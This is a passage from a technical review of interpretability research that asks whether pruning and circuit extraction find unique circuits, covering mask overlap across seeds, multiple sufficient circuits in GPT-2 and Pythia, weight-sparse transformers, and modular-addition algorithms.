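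Even a careful measurement could understate the overlap, because each connection joins two units and both must be matched correctly. If 70 per cent of the units in each of two neighbouring layers are matched correctly, only 49 per cent of the connections between those layers are compared with the right connection. Two masks of density 0.10 that are identical apart from the order of their units would then appear to share about 54 per cent of their connections. If half the units were matched correctly, the figure would be about 33 per cent. A high overlap after alignment would be strong evidence of shared wiring, but a moderate one could result from either different wiring or poor matching.

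Making units distinguishable before training might also avoid the need for alignment. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) describes removing the same random connections from a network before every training run. Each unit then has its own pattern of missing inputs, so the units are no longer interchangeable. Networks trained this way had lower barriers between them than ordinary ones, but removing 80 or 90 per cent of the weights made the networks untrainable. Removing fewer connections and then pruning as usual would allow masks to be compared by position, if the missing connections are enough to keep units in the same roles across runs.

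### Sparse networks that drift apart

In *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020) measured overlap after matching for a different kind of network, one that is sparse from the start. They used Sparse Evolutionary Training, which begins with random connections. After every epoch, it removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections at random positions.

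The method compares two such networks by the inputs each hidden unit receives. The distance between two units is the Jaccard distance between their sets of inputs, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs the units to minimize the total distance. The method reorders the first layer to match this pairing, then repeats the process for each later layer. The distance between the networks is the average over layers, and it ranges from zero for identical wiring to one for no shared connections.

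In the first hidden layer, where the inputs are pixels with fixed labels, the chosen order of units gives the smallest possible distance, so unit order can't explain a large distance there. In later layers, it could explain part of a large distance, because a poor choice of order in one layer affects the next.

Liu and colleagues made ten networks with a density of 0.6 per cent, each differing from the one before in 1 per cent of its connections, and trained them on Fashion-MNIST. The distances between them started near zero, with a maximum of about 0.2, and grew to about 0.6 over 190 epochs. Test accuracies were between 87.3 and 88.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, ten networks with unrelated starting connections remained far apart after training, and their accuracies were also similar (64.9 to 65.6 per cent).

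A distance of 0.6 is large, but matched units still share a little over half of their inputs. Some of the distance comes from random regrowth. Each epoch replaced a fifth of the connections, so two networks that otherwise agreed would still be about 0.33 apart. New connections that happen to be useful can also stay, which lets early chance differences accumulate. Pruning a dense network involves no such regrowth, so the 0.6 figure can't be applied to lottery tickets. But very different wirings can do a task equally well even when their units are reordered to match as closely as possible, and that finding does apply to lottery tickets.

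Liu, Mocanu and colleagues (2021), in *Selfish Sparse RNN Training*, ran similar comparisons on recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. They paired units by the correlation of their activities, then measured how much the networks' connections differed. Two networks that started with identical connections and weights but were trained with different seeds ended up with very different connections and similar performance.

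When new connections went where the gradient was largest, meaning where a change would reduce the error fastest, two networks with the same start stayed closer together than with the random regrowth described above. Two networks with different starting connections moved steadily towards each other during training, which did not happen with random regrowth. Each comparison involves only one pair of networks, but the results suggest that how far repeated runs agree depends on the rule for choosing connections as well as on the task.

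## Does pruning one trained network twice give the same circuit?

Pruning the same trained network twice avoids the problem of matching units across networks. If the weights stay frozen, two different masks keep different parts of the network, and the difference can only come from the pruning runs.

### Twelve seeds on GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights. They learned edge masks with 12 seeds for each of three tasks. The table gives an example of each task, the target sparsity, and the Jaccard similarity expected between two random masks of that sparsity.

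| Task | Example | Right answer | Target sparsity (%) | Jaccard by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a bag to … | Anna | 97.5 | 0.013 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from 1743 to 17… | any number from 44 to 99 | 99.0 | 0.005 |
| Gendered pronoun | Evan is a great friend, isn't … | he | 97.0 | 0.015 |

The twelve circuits for each task form 66 pairs, whose similarities were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, or 30 to 140 times the chance value. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges counted this way, so an IOI circuit has about 800. Two such circuits with a similarity of 0.6 share about 600 edges, and each has about 200 that the other lacks.

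The chance values in the table are easy to exceed because Edge Pruning also removes whole components, and two runs that keep the same components will share more edges. For IOI, the target was to switch off 72 per cent of the components. If two runs kept the same 28 per cent and chose at random among the edges between those components, their similarity would be about 0.19. The actual similarity is higher, so the runs must also agree on many individual edges.

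The circuits from different seeds were almost equally sparse and matched the full model's outputs almost equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant. The pairwise similarities are compatible with that, but they don't show how large the vital part is. A similarity of 0.6 could mean that about 600 edges appear in all 12 IOI circuits. It could also arise if each run kept each of about 1,080 useful edges with a probability of 75 per cent, but then only about 34 edges would appear in all 12 circuits. Counting how many runs keep each edge would distinguish between these possibilities.

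In another experiment, they removed single edges from a circuit and from the full model and compared the damage. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. But some edges mattered to the circuit even though removing them barely affected the full model. This suggests that the full model has other ways to do what those edges do, and that pruning removed those alternatives. The edges that mattered only to the circuit are probably the ones that change from seed to seed, though the experiment didn't test this.

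Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small models with known circuits, which they made using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. Compiled models probably contain few redundant paths, so this result shows that the method can find the correct circuit, but not how much its circuits would vary between runs on a model like GPT-2.

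### Pruning a whole language model

Agreement was much lower in *DRPruning* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which pruned a language model for general use. It reduced Llama2-7B from 6.7 billion weights to 1.3 billion, with the number of layers, attention heads and other parts fixed in advance. Its score counts the parts that both masks remove as well as those that both keep. Two random masks would on average score 62.5 per cent for layers, because each keeps three quarters of them, and 50 per cent for everything else, because each keeps half.

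| Part | Kept | Agreement by chance (%) | Agreement between seeds (%) | Share of the way from chance to full agreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 24 of 32 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 50 |
| Attention heads | 16 of 32 per layer | 50 | 68.9 | 38 |
| Hidden dimensions | 2,048 of 4,096 | 50 | 60.3 | 21 |
| Units inside MLP blocks | 5,504 of 11,008 per layer | 50 | 56.4 | 13 |

For layers, 81.3 per cent means that two runs share 21 of the 24 layers they keep, compared with 18 by chance. For the units inside MLP blocks, knowing one run's mask barely helps predict the other's. These are averages over only three pairs of runs. Deng and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the pruned models predicted text. Masks from runs with different mixtures of training data agreed about as well as masks from runs that differed only in the seed.

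In this experiment, Deng and colleagues trained the weights along with the masks, but at a far lower learning rate. The masks also settled early. After 800 of 3,200 steps, more than 95 per cent of the mask decisions matched the final ones. The weights therefore had little time to drift apart before the masks were nearly final.

The low agreement may be due more to the goal than to the method. A circuit for one narrow task can leave out most of the model, but general language ability uses a large part of it, so pruning for general ability has to remove useful parts. The average score on 15 benchmarks fell from 58 to 36 per cent, then rose to 47 per cent after further training. If many parts are about equally useful, it makes little difference which ones a run removes.

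### Three causes of disagreement

Two pruning runs on one network can disagree for three reasons, which have different consequences for interpreting a circuit.

One possible explanation for getting different circuits from the same network is that the extraction is unstable. Each pruning run may keep some edges that do nothing and remove some that matter, with chance determining which. If so, a better procedure would give more consistent circuits.

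The network may also contain several minimal subgraphs, each of which can do the task when the rest of the network is switched off. Even a perfect search can't single out one of them without a further criterion.

Finally, the intact model may itself be redundant, with two working routes, so it can still do the task if one is cut. The six-weight network for "is *a* larger than *b*?" is an example, because either hidden unit can do the task alone.

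A network can have several minimal subgraphs without being redundant. For example, in a circuit that outputs the XOR of six components, the disjoint pairs $v_2, v_4$ and $v_3, v_5$ each give the right answer in isolation. But if $v_2$ and $v_4$ are removed from the full circuit, the output is always 0, because the remaining $v_1$ cancels out $v_3$ and $v_5$. So showing that two subgraphs each work in isolation doesn't show that the intact model has two working mechanisms. Testing for redundancy requires removing one subgraph and running the rest of the model.

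### Two circuits that barely overlap

The 12 seeds may understate how different two good circuits can be, because every run used the same search. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. They learned one circuit, then searched again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. They also set removed edges to zero instead of giving them activity from a corrupted input, so each circuit had to work without help from the rest of the model.

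For IOI on GPT-2, this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both got every answer right, but they share only 96 edges (a Jaccard similarity of 0.041), compared with about 46 for random circuits of the same sizes. The agreement between seeds in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence that only one good circuit exists.

Chen and colleagues argue that such mechanisms coexist in normal operation rather than only taking over after damage, but their own removal test casts doubt on whether the two circuits work independently in the intact model. Accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent when the first circuit was removed and to 45.8 per cent when the second was, while guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model could no longer do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are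 crucial, or the other remaining edges interfere, as $v_1$ does in the XOR example. The search also includes a completeness term, which favours circuits whose removal damages the task. The result is good evidence that the model contains several sufficient subgraphs, but not that they are redundant.

Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits for IOI, and the part shared by all of them shrank as the number of circuits grew. They even found a circuit with only three edges. None of those edges was indispensable, because the search still found good circuits when it had to avoid any one of them.

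A circuit this small may be a shortcut that gets a perfect score without doing what the intact model does. In IOI, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so a hypothetical component that lowers each name's score in proportion to how often it appears would always choose correctly.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the edges that differ between circuits matter. They used Pythia language models of five sizes and a copying task. The model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from less common to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each model and each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits, drawing new words each time, for a total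 of 75.

They used a greedy procedure called ACDC, which removes an edge if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted input changes the output by less than a set threshold. The table compares circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last column shows a circuit's accuracy on words from another draw of the same band, relative to its accuracy on its own draw.

| Model | Edges kept (%) | Jaccard by chance | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Relative accuracy on another draw |
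| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 30.9 | 0.183 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3 | 0.066 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4 | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1 | 0.048 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8 | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges recurred in all three extractions from a frequency band, yet the circuits were as accurate on each other's data as on their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that the procedure picks from a set of interchangeable subgraphs. These repeats change the words and not just a seed, so they test slightly more than the 12 GPT-2 runs did. Changing the frequency band as well lowered the similarity by only 0.013 to 0.032.

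Some of the disagreement clearly comes from unstable extraction. Of the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions, just 1 per cent recurred in all three extractions, and these edges can't do the task alone. Keeping only the edges found in most extractions also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that not every run had found all the edges the task needs.

Single runs also recover a common circuit imperfectly. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reach only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Including every edge found in at least three conditions closes at least 99 per cent of the gap in all models except the smallest. A run can apparently miss some of these edges and still perform well because it keeps substitutes.

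None of the models seems to contain a complete spare mechanism. When Makou and colleagues cut out a circuit, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the others. A spare could still exist, because the cut edges carry signals from the corrupted input that might mask its effect. Smaller redundancies are also possible. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which some attention heads took over when researchers switched off others.

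### How interchangeable are these circuits?

Makou and colleagues also tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, for example from 88 to 86 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. They call the structural differences between the bands' circuits "phantom specialization", because a circuit that looks specialized for one band works almost as well on the others.

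They also report a test that adds each band's own edges to the common core. On other bands, the added edges give 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit they give on their own band. But in every model, the benefit equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything outside the core, not only the edges unique to one band. If so, this test is the same as running the full circuit on other bands and adds no further evidence.

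In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better to higher-frequency words than to lower-frequency ones, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1 per cent on higher-frequency words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7 per cent on lower-frequency words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Still, the high-frequency circuits fail on more than a quarter of the rarer words, so the two kinds of circuit aren't fully interchangeable.

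The circuits may also make different mistakes. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. With accuracies between 88 and 96 per cent, circuits whose mistakes were unrelated would agree in this way on 79 to 92 per cent of examples. This comparison is rough because it pools the models, but it provides no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples.

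Two other experiments are better evidence for a shared mechanism. Makou and colleagues copied the model's internal activity at the final word of one prompt into its run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These models must therefore represent the answer similarly for common and rare words, at least at that stage.

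The other experiment tested whether the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. It used small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, switching off parts showed that the two rules relied on different components, and circuit extraction found both the structural and the functional difference.

The main tests gave similar results when repeated on subject–verb agreement. Circuits differed between word-frequency bands, but those found in one band also worked on others. The asymmetry did not recur, since circuits from high-frequency words transferred better in four of the five models.

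Some tests of circuits keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Under these tests, an incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect, and two circuits with different edges can look the same because their components match.

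### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

A model with fewer connections should contain fewer alternative circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

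They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, which are individual neurons and similarly small parts of the model. Each mask entry is 0 or 1 when the model runs, but the gradient is computed as if the jump between them were a smooth curve. They trained the mask to minimize the task loss and the circuit's size together, aiming for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent on a typical example. Removed nodes stay fixed at their average activity on the training text.

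The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predicted text about equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues claim that their circuits are sufficient for the tasks, because fixing everything else at its average preserves performance, and necessary, because removing the circuit ruins performance. They also make the stronger claim that the circuits faithfully implement the model's own computation.

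Gao and colleagues' best evidence for it comes from a task that requires closing nested lists with the right number of brackets. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal should weaken in longer lists. They predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and the full, unpruned model did. A test like this supports a circuit more strongly than accuracy on the original task does, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

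### One hundred pruning runs on one sparse model

A 2026 replication tested the stronger claim on weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. It confirmed the main finding, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss, on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but they often did something different from the full model.

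One task was a simplified version of IOI. After a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to choose "him", to match the first name. The pruning examples always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well. One matches the first name's gender, and the other chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. On a prompt with two male names, the second rule gives the wrong answer.

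The researcher pruned one model 100 times, with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits whose loss was below 0.15. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.89 on different-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. Many of the circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they contained only the rule that fails there. They failed in the same way as mask C in the six-weight network, which passed a test set that didn't include the pair (1, 3).

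The full model must rely mainly on something other than the failing rule. It might still use that rule a little, which would help explain why the model is less sure when both names have the same gender. In that case, those circuits would contain a real but minor part of the model. Alternatively, pruning might have created the rule. Either way, the seed determined which explanation the researcher got.

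A nonsense task shows that pruning can create behaviour. The researcher pruned for circuits that predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, where the right words are "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for a nonsense task.

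Deleting parts can produce such behaviour by removing one of two effects that cancel out. Suppose one node raises the score of "is" after male names and another lowers it by the same amount. If pruning removes only the second node, the pruned model predicts "is" after male names, which the full model never did.

Individual nodes also changed roles. In one circuit for the simplified IOI task, a node responded to female names, but in the full model it responded to male names. In another circuit, a node tracked the gender of the first name only after pruning. A node in a third circuit detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. The circuit for the pronoun task left out a step. In the full model, an attention head attended strongly to the earlier name. In the circuit, the head attended equally to every word, which worked only because the remaining nodes barely responded to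 anything except names.

The researcher who ran the replication removed nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Using the average might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The failures therefore may not apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

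Layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activity to a standard size, may also have distorted the circuits. Pruning leaves less activity, so the final rescaling amplifies it more and turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this change doesn't solve the problem.

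The 100 runs were also not fully independent, because the researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for every seed. An unlucky choice of settings could have pushed many runs towards the failing rule, so the share of bad circuits may differ under other settings.

Earlier work on dense models found a similar split. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) reported that subnetworks of a single fine-tuned language model can perform similarly on familiar data but generalize very differently. All the subnetworks shared a set of attention heads, which seemed to compute shallow features that don't generalize. The subnetworks that generalized well had additional heads that built on these features.

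The parts that differ between subnetworks are not always interchangeable. In the copying task, circuits with very different edges had similar accuracy on new words of the same kind. But in *The Heuristic Core*, the extra heads determined whether a subnetwork's rule generalized, which would not show up in tests on data similar to the training data.

### Groups of neurons that change an answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested uniqueness by looking for sets of neurons that are enough to change an answer, whereas pruning looks for parts that are enough to preserve one. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 of their subsets, so no alternative set among those 12 could be missed.

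The main questions have two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", for example, the model must first identify Simba, then Scar. Yavuz overwrote the 12 neurons with the activity they have when the model answers only the first step, and the model then preferred Simba to Scar. Similar shifts occurred on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Overwriting 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

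The smallest subset that changed an answer usually had only a few neurons, ranging from one to eight depending on the question and model. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where all 12 neurons together changed Qwen's answer, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

These separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and overwriting any one of six neurons reduces the lead by 1.1 points. If these reductions add up, overwriting any three neurons is enough to change the answer, so there are 20 minimal subsets, which form 10 pairs of non-overlapping subsets. If the lead were 4 points, changing the answer would take four neurons, and any two groups of four out of six must overlap.

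The data look much like this. Adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. Non-overlapping subsets were also more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. Pruning can produce several minimal circuits for the same reason, because a limit on the allowed loss is also a threshold, and many combinations of small contributions may meet it.

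The groups worked well on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. But they were not entirely specific to the intermediate answer, since overwriting them with activity from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the right answer's lead considerably.

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relies on rather than information about a particular city. A circuit that researchers find by zeroing parts can include neurons like these.

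The study is small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and it changed activity only at the last word of the prompt. Its findings about uniqueness apply only to the 12 neurons selected for each question, so other neurons might provide alternatives even where every successful subset overlapped. The non-overlapping subsets each reversed the lead, but nobody has checked whether each one also changes what the model writes. Yavuz had the models write out their answers only with all 12 neurons overwritten.

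## Do separately trained networks share an algorithm even when their wiring differs?

Two networks trained for the same task can differ in many weights that contribute nothing to it. If pruning removed only those weights, both networks might shrink to the same core. Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) proposed this in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* and tested it in a research project lasting a week and a half. They call the core a skeleton, meaning the weights and neurons whose removal would ruin a network's performance.

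### The argument for one shared skeleton

The weights of a large network can usually change a little without increasing its error. Some researchers conjecture that such changes connect all the best networks for a task in one level region of low error, called a Rashomon ridge. Others dispute this. Udell and colleagues assume that the ridge exists and argue as follows:

1. Any two optimal networks lie on the ridge, so a series of small changes can turn one into the other without increasing the error on the way.
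2. A small change that leaves the error alone can't replace the network's internal machinery. That would take a large jump, or a detour through networks that work badly.
3. So all networks on the ridge share the same machinery, and the sparsest one shows it most clearly.

Step 2 is the weak point, because many small changes can add up to a large one. We can mix the outputs of the two XOR networks, A (which counts the ones) and B (which has a unit for each input that is 1 alone), as *t*A + (1 − *t*)B. The mixture gives exactly the right output on all four inputs for every *t* from 0 to 1. Gradually lowering *t* from 1 to 0 therefore replaces A's mechanism with B's without causing any error.

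Udell and colleagues address this possibility in a footnote, arguing that an optimal network can't hold a second skeleton in reserve because it could lower its error by using it. But in the XOR mixture, there is no error left to lower. Where a second skeleton would help, it follows only that an optimal network uses both, not that it has just one. Charlie Steiner, a reader, raised a similar objection, suggesting that unused neurons could gradually turn into a different model, which could then replace the original. Park agreed that this could happen, even if rarely.

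If all the best networks lie in one connected region of weight space, they can't all share a core made of the same weights in the same positions. Reordering a network's hidden units moves its weights to different positions but leaves the network equally good, so the region would include both versions. At most, the networks could share a core once their hidden units are reordered to match.

### Comparing pruned networks on handwritten digits

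Udell and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and expected pruning to make them identical or at least very similar. They continued training with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights:

$$f_\lambda(w) = (1-\lambda)\,f(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $f(w)$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate, however small the weight already is, so many weights end up at or near zero. Udell and colleagues then deleted all weights below a cutoff of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. Even the highest cutoff did not reduce accuracy much.

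Udell and colleagues compared the networks by running them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks had never seen digits and had no correct answers to give, so the task did not force their outputs to agree. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the outputs, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They compared 56 models, including versions with different amounts of regularisation and pruning, and a third network trained with L1 regularisation from the start. Most pairs scored above 0.6, but pruning did not make the two networks converge. The one outlier had also become worse at its original task.

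This is weak evidence against a shared skeleton. Two networks could have the same wiring and still respond differently to digits because their remaining weights differ slightly. Even on ordinary test photographs, networks with reordered copies of one mask disagreed on one image in ten. The L1 penalty may also have failed to reach the sparsest network on the ridge. In the XOR example, the penalty is larger for a mixture than for either mechanism alone, so training would tend to remove one of them, but the starting point would determine which.

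High similarity would also have been weak evidence for a shared algorithm. If the outputs are probabilities, two networks that assigned 10 per cent to every class for every digit would score 1, whatever their wiring. Udell and colleagues give no score for unrelated networks, so it is hard to tell whether 0.6 is high. They also didn't compare which connections survived pruning.

### Adding numbers on a circle

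A better test needs networks whose algorithm is known. The best-studied examples are networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, so 3 + 5 = 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. The network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The steps are:

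1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.
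4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4, which is the position of 1. The table shows the scores for every possible answer.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
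| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| All three | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads the runners-up by only 0.38. The lead grows to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three. A single frequency gives a much smaller lead at larger moduli. At modulus 113, the lead is about 0.0015, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

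The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded mainly uses five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Removing these five reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. This fit is much stronger evidence about a mechanism than matching accuracy, because the formula predicts the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones.

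### The frequencies depend on the seed

Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another when the modulus is prime. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 7 turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct. A network that uses frequency 2 on the original numbers does the same thing as one that uses frequency 1 on the doubled numbers. Every pair of frequencies in the example gives the correct answer the same lead of 1.60.

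In practice, different seeds do give different frequencies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, report the frequencies of four transformers trained to add modulo 113:

| Network | Frequencies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Across the six pairs of networks, the only match is the frequency 56, which networks 1 and 3 share. Random sets of the same sizes would produce 1.3 matches on average. So the frequencies overlap about as much as chance would predict, although all four networks use the same kind of algorithm. Four networks are too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies.

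He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how the starting weights can determine the frequencies. Each hidden neuron's weights start as a mixture of all frequencies. They prove, for a simplified version of training, that one frequency grows much faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. This is the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best initial match between the neuron's incoming and outgoing waves. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, but the competition is between frequencies within each neuron and doesn't involve a mask.

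Separately trained networks sometimes use the same set of frequencies, depending partly on their architecture. He and colleagues' main network adds modulo 23 with 512 hidden neurons, which together cover all 11 possible frequencies. In a network this wide, the seed can change which neuron has which frequency without changing the overall set. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number typically use every frequency. Adding more layers, or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers, reduces the set to a handful.

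McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which helps explain why so many different sets work. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead of more than 0.4, over 200 times the lead from a single frequency.

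### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that place numbers on circles may still combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods found in transformers trained to add modulo 59.

The "clock" method, described by Nanda and colleagues, adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The network only has to discard which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

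The two methods give different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, the sums 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the right answer leads by 0.38 for all three pairs in the clock, but by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.08 in the pizza, because the numbers in each successive pair are farther apart on the circle. With an even modulus, two numbers can be opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and carries no information. Other frequencies can compensate. For example, at frequency 2 modulo 7, 6 and 2 are close together.

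Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to weight all inputs equally. When they reduced each network's number representations to a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between *a* and *b*, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the single-circle scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of answers right with one circle. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right and the ordinary network got all of them right.

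Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between these two cases. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks near the boundary may use both methods, on different circles. Zhong and colleagues say the starting weights also matter, but these experiments are mainly evidence about architecture.

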